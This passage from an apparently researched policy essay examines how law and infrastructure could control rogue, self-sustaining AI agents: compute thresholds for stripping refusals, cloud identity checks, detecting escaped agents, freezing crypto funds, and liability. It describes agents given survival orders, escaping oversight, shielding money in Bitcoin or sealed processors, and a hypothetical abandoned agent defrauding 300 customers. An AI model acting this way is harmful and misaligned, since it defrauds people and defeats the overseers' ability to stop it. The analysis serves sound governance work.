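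What about people who change a model later? The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that they become providers themselves only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. To see what this means for someone who strips a guardrail, take an invented model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the weights times the tokens:

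6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 10^25

This model is right at the limit for systemic risk. A third of its training corresponds to almost 5.7 trillion tokens. If removing the model's refusals takes 10 million tokens, again an invented figure, a person could do it more than half a million times before reaching the one-third threshold.

| What someone does to a finished model | Share of the original training compute | Over one third? |
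|---|---|---|
| Writes an order to survive into the system prompt | 0% | No |
| Switches off a filter that came with the model | 0% | No |
| Strips refusals with 10 million tokens | 0.00006% | No |
| Retrains a model as heavily as O'Brien and colleagues did in their biology experiment | 0.05% | No |
| Continues training on 6 trillion tokens | 35% | Yes |

The threshold is based on effort, which is a very poor guide to danger when guardrails are removed. The less effort it takes to make a model unsafe, the more certain it is that the person who does so falls below the threshold. The two most relevant ways to give a system a survival goal, writing a prompt and building a scaffold, don't involve any training.

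The one-third figure is only an indication, though. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's analysis, explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could well change its systemic risk significantly, so the Commission might argue that whoever did it has become a provider. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission has said it will base enforcement on them, and it presents the high threshold as a way to spare most people who fine-tune models.

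Suppose the Commission did treat the malicious downloader as a provider. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, anyone who becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model by modifying it takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. Someone who plans to misuse a model would not send that notification. Many downloaders would also keep the modified model to themselves, so they would not be putting anything on the market. The classification would be more useful against a group that publishes copies with the guardrails removed, because publication is visible and the Commission could demand that the group comply.

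The threshold mostly helps the start-up, which can fine-tune an open model for its own agent and accidentally weaken the safety training without taking on any of a model provider's duties, though other parts of the Act may apply to its product. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the threshold applies only to outsiders. If the developer fine-tunes its own model, however slightly, the result is still the same model and the developer keeps its duties as provider.

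The Commission had a good reason for this choice. Millions of people adapt models for harmless purposes, and making each of them write a risk assessment would achieve little. A better rule for this problem would depend on what the modification does. For example, it could exempt all fine-tuning except the deliberate removal of safeguards from models above the systemic-risk limit. Such a rule would still be hard to enforce against private individuals, but it would cover people who publish copies without safeguards, and it would avoid legal disputes about computing power.

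### Later American laws and promises

After the veto, California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user. The main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027.

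SB 53 does little about guardrails that other people remove from a released model. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights, but they have no general duty to answer for changes others make to released ones. SB 1047 would have imposed that duty. SB 53 is better suited to accidents inside a company, because it also requires developers to explain how they handle the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. Something close to this happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

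In September 2026 President Donald Trump and six large technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditing, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so it adds no legal duty even for the companies that signed it, and the start-up and the downloader aren't parties to it. It could make the companies' own tests more credible, which matters for deciding whether to publish a model, but a company that fails an audit can still decide for itself what to do.

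### International control

All these rules apply only within certain borders, but model weights can be copied across them. In the FAQ, Bengio proposes putting the most capable general AI in the hands of neutral international organisations, which he describes as a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and CERN. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material into weapons. CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund and share. The new organisations would build safe AI for their members, including AI to defend against rogue systems. They would keep their weights and code private, along with some of the engineering tricks needed to make them work. Governments would watch for secret projects in other countries and punish them, under agreements "with real teeth".

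The comparison with nuclear inspection fits the training of a model better than what happens afterwards. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre and a large power supply, which inspectors could find. The trained model, however, is a file. With a trillion weights stored at one byte each, it takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive, so no inspector could verify that a country had only one copy. An international body could probably detect the training of a new rogue model more easily than the theft and modification of an existing one. Bengio also regretted that the EU's Code did not cover data centres, so even Europe's rules left out the facilities that are easiest to inspect.

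The countries that matter most are the United States and China, and they disagree about who should lead the governance of AI. China wants the United Nations to play the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). At home, China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing. It has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, which Anthropic favours. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping, the US announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents.

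An incident channel would be useful if an agent were found on American or Chinese servers and each government suspected the other of sending it, but it wouldn't limit what anyone may build. A treaty on releasing weights would be much harder to negotiate, partly because it would hurt Chinese companies more. Many of China's leading developers publish their weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, so a ban would take away part of what Chinese companies offer and leave the American companies' main business intact. China might still agree if it believed that its own open models could be used against it, and Framework 3.0 shows that Chinese officials have noticed this risk.

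### The objection from surveillance

Some critics fear the measures against rogue AI more than rogue AI itself. In the FAQ, an imagined critic describes a government that uses the threat of extinction to justify cameras around people's necks and a monitor on every keyboard. Bengio also firmly rejects such surveillance. He thinks a surveillance dictatorship would not even prevent rogue AI, because the government would focus on keeping its power, and its leaders might convince themselves that they would be safe from any accident.

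He replies that democracies already watch certain dangerous activities without watching everyone. Governments monitor large movements of money and restrict weapons, nuclear material and human cloning. This is convincing for the training of large models, which few organisations can afford and which happens in a limited number of places. It is much less convincing for fine-tuning and prompting. O'Brien and colleagues' longest retraining runs needed only two rented chips and less than a day, and a prompt needs no special equipment. Catching every such case in advance would require something close to the monitored keyboards.

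Keeping a few dozen companies from publishing their most dangerous weights requires far less intrusion than checking what millions of people do with them. This is a strong argument for controlling release and accepting that some misuse of already published models will go undetected. Some of Bengio's own proposals are more intrusive. To protect democracy from fake accounts, he suggests requiring people to register in person for any internet account that lets them act online. This would also make it harder for an AI agent to open accounts, but it would end most anonymity, including for people with good reasons to want it.

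### Who would hold the power?

Bengio accepts that if powerful AI is kept from most people, someone will still have it. He wants a broad, representative group to govern superhuman AI, with the profits shared among everyone. In his view, people can benefit from a technology without each having the right to own it. He warns that preventive rules must not add to the power of a few companies, whose power he already considers unfair.

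China's state press made the same complaint about the companies. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development in September 2026, *China Daily* compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to CNA's version of the article on China's preparations. The newspaper has an obvious national interest in making this complaint, but companies that are ahead do have a commercial reason to support rules that preserve their lead.

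Bengio's reply depends on institutions that don't yet exist. Restrictions would concentrate power immediately, whereas the representative body and the sharing of profits might come years later or not at all. Exempting small companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue limit, is a partial remedy. It protects small competitors from burdensome rules, but it also exempts careless start-ups. Lawmakers can reduce that conflict by basing duties on what a model can do once its guardrails are removed. Dangerous models would then be covered whatever the company's size, and small companies with harmless models would have little to prove.

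### What science would lose

Much of the research on how a model represents information and whether its safeguards hold requires access to its weights. Bengio says that most research should remain open, because most AI systems pose no catastrophic risk, and that specialised systems are much safer than general ones. He wants oversight of the remaining research, and points to the university ethics boards that already review risky experiments. Tse and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers and auditors access to models that are too dangerous to publish.

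Vetted access would preserve much safety research, though the people who grant it could favour well-known institutions or keep out critics. Vetting also works less well in an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, because it had found the more tightly restricted American models less useful for the job, The Straits Times reported. Under a licensing system, Hugging Face would have had to get approval for a similarly capable, less restricted model before the attack, or from a regulator able to grant it within hours.

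## Rules on running agents: infrastructure, money and liability

Rules on releasing models can't stop someone who already has a copy from running it. But that person still needs computing power, accounts on other people's services and a way to pay, and governments can regulate the companies that supply these. Several proposals therefore concern those companies. Others try to establish who is responsible for an agent when the person who launched it is gone.

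### Knowing the customer

Banks have to identify their customers before opening an account. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a similar duty for American cloud providers, which rent out computing power, covering their foreign customers. According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to make the same checks. The White House's *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* first called for these checks in 2021, along with a record of how each customer pays, including any cryptocurrency wallet. That record would be especially useful for tracing AI agents, because a wallet may be the only link between an agent's various accounts.

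Industry groups objected to the proposed identity checks. ITIF, a technology think tank, complained in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published little evidence of the threat or of how the checks would reduce it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought programmes to deter abuse would work better. In March 2025, AGORA's database of AI laws still listed the rule as not enacted, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says a 2023 executive order imposed these checks, but that order only led to the proposal.

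In November 2026 BIS issued a different rule, which took effect on 19 November, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Suppliers of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS presumes the supplier knows of a violation if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information. The law firm doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this, since the bureau had earlier supported a bill to grant it, which Congress never passed.

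The new BIS rule on remote access to US AI chips would hardly ever affect a single agent. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and an agent on a server with eight would use about 1% of that. The rule also wouldn't cover an American or European who launched an agent, because their countries aren't on its list.

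Audits of computing power have the same difficulty with scale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total use twice a year, calculated like this:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose an agent runs for half a year on eight chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 30% of their capacity. It would perform 8 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 15.7 million seconds, or about 4 × 10^22 operations. That is less than half a percent of the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Audits of computing use help find large training runs, but they would miss an agent that is only covering its own running costs.

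An identity check could cover even a small agent because it applies at any scale. It fails if the operator owns the hardware, uses a false identity or rents from a company in a country without the rule. It also shows who opened the account, but not whether anyone still oversees what runs on it.

### Watching for unusual purchases

Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns of automated buying. For example, a self-sustaining agent might rent servers in three countries overnight and pay for them from one wallet, without any person logging in. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on 14 interviews with specialists in AI, security and open-source investigation to study how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They think the most reliable place to look is the traffic to the few companies that run the strongest models.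 Billing records could also help.

But their interviewees found that a rogue agent's use of computing power would be hard to distinguish from ordinary automation, such as a busy website adding servers at night with nobody logged in. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also doubts that misuse would take enough computing power to attract a provider's attention. Nobody has tested the methods of Bollinger and colleagues on a real escape, because none has been confirmed.

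Even a good detector would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, ten of which belong to rogue agents. If its software catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags one ordinary account in a thousand, it will flag nine agents and about 1,000 innocent customers. Staff would have to investigate more than a hundred honest accounts for each agent they found, and would be tempted to stop checking.

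Monitoring traffic to model companies also doesn't catch someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals, because that person can run the model on the same rented server as the rest of the agent. Only the hosting company would see anything unusual. It could learn more by inspecting what its customers run, but that would intrude on all of them, and it wouldn't work on the sealed processors that Spore.fun used.

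### Identifiers for agents

An identifier would let a shop, bank or hosting company check who is responsible for an agent before doing business with it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose in *How to Count AIs* an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, run by AI systems and owned by people whose names would be on record. Each of the company's actions would need a secure digital certificate, and a contract or payment without one would have no legal effect as an act of the company. The AI manager could pass on limited permissions, such as permission to spend $50 on a server but not to borrow money.

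A malicious operator would never apply for a certificate, and Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough. Businesses would therefore have to turn away agents without one. They would also have to recognise agents posing as human customers, which is getting harder. Unlike checks by cloud providers, an identifier could still matter when an agent runs on private hardware, as long as the agent trades with other people.

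| Measure | Who must act | What they would see | On private hardware | Abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Cloud providers | The name and means of payment of whoever opened the account | Fails, since there is no provider | Fails if the local law doesn't require checks |
| Monitoring of purchases | Cloud providers and companies that run models | Sudden automated buying of servers or model use | Mostly fails | Weak, because purchases spread over several countries look small in each |
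| Agent identifiers | Owners, and the businesses that deal with their agents | A certificate that leads to a named person, or no certificate | Can work when the agent trades with others | Fails where businesses accept agents without one |

### Freezing an agent's money

A bank can freeze an account because it controls the money, but no company controls a cryptocurrency wallet in this way, and Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable one at the network level. A court can order an agent to pay its victims but can't make the transfer without the key. If the key is inside a sealed processor, police could seize the machine and still be unable to read the key. Switching the machine off would stop the spending if there were no other copy of the key, but the money would then be stuck and the victims would get nothing.

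Authorities have a better chance of freezing an agent's money when it passes through a company. An exchange can freeze coins a customer has deposited. Tether and Circle, which issue the most widely used dollar-linked coins, can block a wallet from moving them. Nobody can block a wallet from moving Bitcoin, so an agent built to keep its money from being frozen would hold its reserves in Bitcoin. It would then risk being unable to pay for its server if the price fell.

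Some hosting companies and model services accept cryptocurrency directly, so an agent might never need an exchange. Regulators could forbid those businesses from taking payments from a listed wallet. The agent could move its coins to a new wallet, but most blockchains are public, so investigators can often trace the transfer.

The rules on money laundering also assume that a person holds the account. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that make payments, asks whether the "customer" is the person who deployed the agent or the company that provided the model. It notes that the EU's cryptocurrency law would require a licence for platforms that host agents' wallets. This would give the authorities a company they could order to freeze an agent's funds, but it would not help with agents that keep their own keys, whose makers most want to prevent interference.

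### Who answers when the operator has gone

Courts currently look for a person or company to hold responsible. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers to go ahead after a teenager's suicide. This approach works when the developer can be found and can pay damages, but it works less well when an agent has spent a year rewriting its own tactics and copying itself since its maker last looked at it. Even if investigators find the maker, they may struggle to show which of that person's choices caused the harm.

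Qu and colleagues propose attaching legal duties to the agent's assets. Authorities could freeze or seize its funds, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond, a sum set aside in advance for victims to claim. People who materially enable or benefit from the agent would remain liable, especially if they left out legally required safeguards.

Liability for those who benefit would be most useful when a developer takes a share of each copy's earnings, because the payments show who benefits and may lead investigators to that person. If the copies keep everything they earn, victims have to find somebody who enabled the agent, which is the rule's other ground for liability. "Enabled" could cover many people and companies, including the hosting company, the author of the scaffold and the company that published the model's weights. Making all of them liable would revive the dispute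 over California's SB 1047. A narrower rule could cover the person who launched the agent and any business that kept serving it after a credible warning.

### Should an agent have legal standing?

Duties attached to an agent's assets would be easier to enforce if the agent could be a party to a lawsuit. Qu and colleagues therefore consider giving it a limited legal personality, like a company's. Victims could sue it and a court could order it to stop, without anyone having to decide that it has human-like rights. But they worry that builders would use this status to avoid liability. Suppose a builder takes $40,000 of an agent's earnings and leaves $500 in its wallet. If a court then orders the agent to pay its victims $60,000 and nobody else is liable, the victims get $500 and the builder keeps the $40,000. Qu and colleagues therefore want other people to remain liable.

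Some American states have passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, forbid them to own property or manage companies, and hold people responsible for harm the systems cause. Such laws prevent the builder in this example from escaping liability by blaming the agent. They don't stop the agent from spending, because it can move the money with the wallet's key whether or not the law recognises it as the owner. They could make seizure a little simpler, because nobody could argue in court that the money belongs to the agent.

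Bengio opposes AI rights because he thinks they would eventually mean people were not allowed to turn AI systems off. He told The Guardian in December 2025 that AI models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments. The dispute over Palisade's shutdown tests shows that the experiments are weaker evidence of a drive to survive than his remark suggests. But his objection holds even without such a drive, because a legal right to exist would give an agent ordered to keep running another way to carry out its operator's order.

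Arbel and colleagues give the best answer. They argue that agents will increasingly make decisions that no person reviews, so punishing the owner will often come too late or fail to address the cause. An agent that risks losing its money and computing power when it breaks the law has a reason to obey, whether or not it is conscious, and they don't claim that AI systems deserve anything. The legal entity they propose, the A-corp, could own property and make contracts, but people would own it.

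A law could let agents own things and be sued without giving them a right to keep running, so Bengio's objection doesn't rule out this proposal. Governments dissolve companies that break the law, but a company can fight its dissolution in court. An agent that stayed online during such a case could use the months to move its money. A law that gave agents any legal status should therefore let the authorities suspend them first and hear the arguments afterwards.

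The incentives pose a more serious problem, because an agent built to survive might respond well to the threat of losing its money but would have just as much reason to hide it. Arbel and colleagues also expect badly managed A-corps to run out of resources and "die", leaving those that pursue their goals coherently. This resembles the selection process that worries Bengio. If enforcement is weak, the survivors will include agents that are good at avoiding it.

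### An abandoned agent that commits fraud

Suppose a developer downloads an open model, removes its refusals and rents a server abroad, paying in cryptocurrency. He tells the agent to run an online shop and to keep itself going whatever happens. After two months he loses interest and forgets the password. The agent keeps paying the hosting bill and starts taking orders for goods it never sends, which earns more. Over the following year it takes $200 each from 300 people, or $60,000. It spends half on hosting and advertising, and has $10,000 left in dollar-linked coins and $20,000 in Bitcoin.

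The hosting company can stop the agent within minutes by switching off the server, if it knows it has reason to. The first warning would probably be customers' complaints, since the server would look normal. The company that registered the shop's web address could take the shop down, but the agent could open another. The model's developer can do nothing about a downloaded copy. A court in the victims' country might need a foreign court's help to compel the hosting company, and if the agent had copied itself to other hosts, each of them would have to act.

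If the issuer freezes the dollar-linked coins and a court can arrange their return, each victim gets back about $33. The Bitcoin can't be recovered unless somebody finds the key. Customers who paid by card might get refunds, which would move the loss to the card companies. The victims could sue the developer if they can identify him. He never ordered a fraud, so a criminal case might fail, but removing the AI's refusals and then abandoning it looks like negligence. A $25,000 bond would raise each victim's share to about $117 even if nobody found him.

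The missing rule would require a named, reachable person to be in charge of any agent that runs unattended, and would require the hosting company to suspend the agent when that person stops answering. Fraud is already illegal, and the hosting company can already turn off its own server. Customer checks would have recorded the developer's name, and a public register could have listed him as the owner, but no rule requires anyone to notice that he has left. If the company had contacted him every three months and waited two weeks for a reply, it would have suspended the agent less than two months after he left, before most of the fraud.

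The hosting company would have to check identity documents or speak to the person, because an agent could answer an email. The agent might then pay someone to pass the check. Qu and colleagues mention a website where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. But anyone who passed the check for an agent would become the responsible person, and investigators could question them.

### Is it worth making such agents rarer?

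Qu and colleagues doubt that these measures can eliminate anonymous agents. Liability deters people who expect to be identified, and an agent may keep running after its maker is no longer involved. Someone with an ideological or malicious motive may not care about the legal risk, especially if launching an agent is cheap. They conclude that regulation may reduce the number of deployments by law-abiding people without eliminating the rest.

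Rules probably can't eliminate these agents, but fewer agents would still mean less harm. The number running at any time is roughly the number launched each year multiplied by their average lifespan in years. If people launch 100 a year and each lasts a year, about 100 are running. A rule that halved launches and cut the average lifespan to 30 days would leave about four. Each agent would also have less time to copy itself, so a growing population could start to shrink.

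The cost of an identity check depends mostly on how many customers have to prove who they are. In an invented example, a million hosting customers each spend ten minutes a year on the check, and their time is worth $30 an hour, so the check costs $5 million a year. If each running agent does $60,000 of damage a year and the check reduces their number from 100 to four, it prevents about $5.8 million of damage, only slightly more than it costs. If the check applies only to the 20,000 customers who run unattended agents or pay in cryptocurrency, it costs $100,000 and would be worth having even if it prevented only a tenth as much damage.

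Limiting the check this way would also spare most people with good reasons to publish anonymously, such as dissidents. Those who pay in cryptocurrency because a bank account would expose them would still lose some protection, but a hosting company could reduce that loss by exempting ordinary websites.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that one very capable agent does more harm than all the others together. Someone building such an agent could buy the hardware and avoid hosting companies. These rules would then apply only when the agent tried to trade, borrow or open an account, and an agent with enough money might not need to for years.
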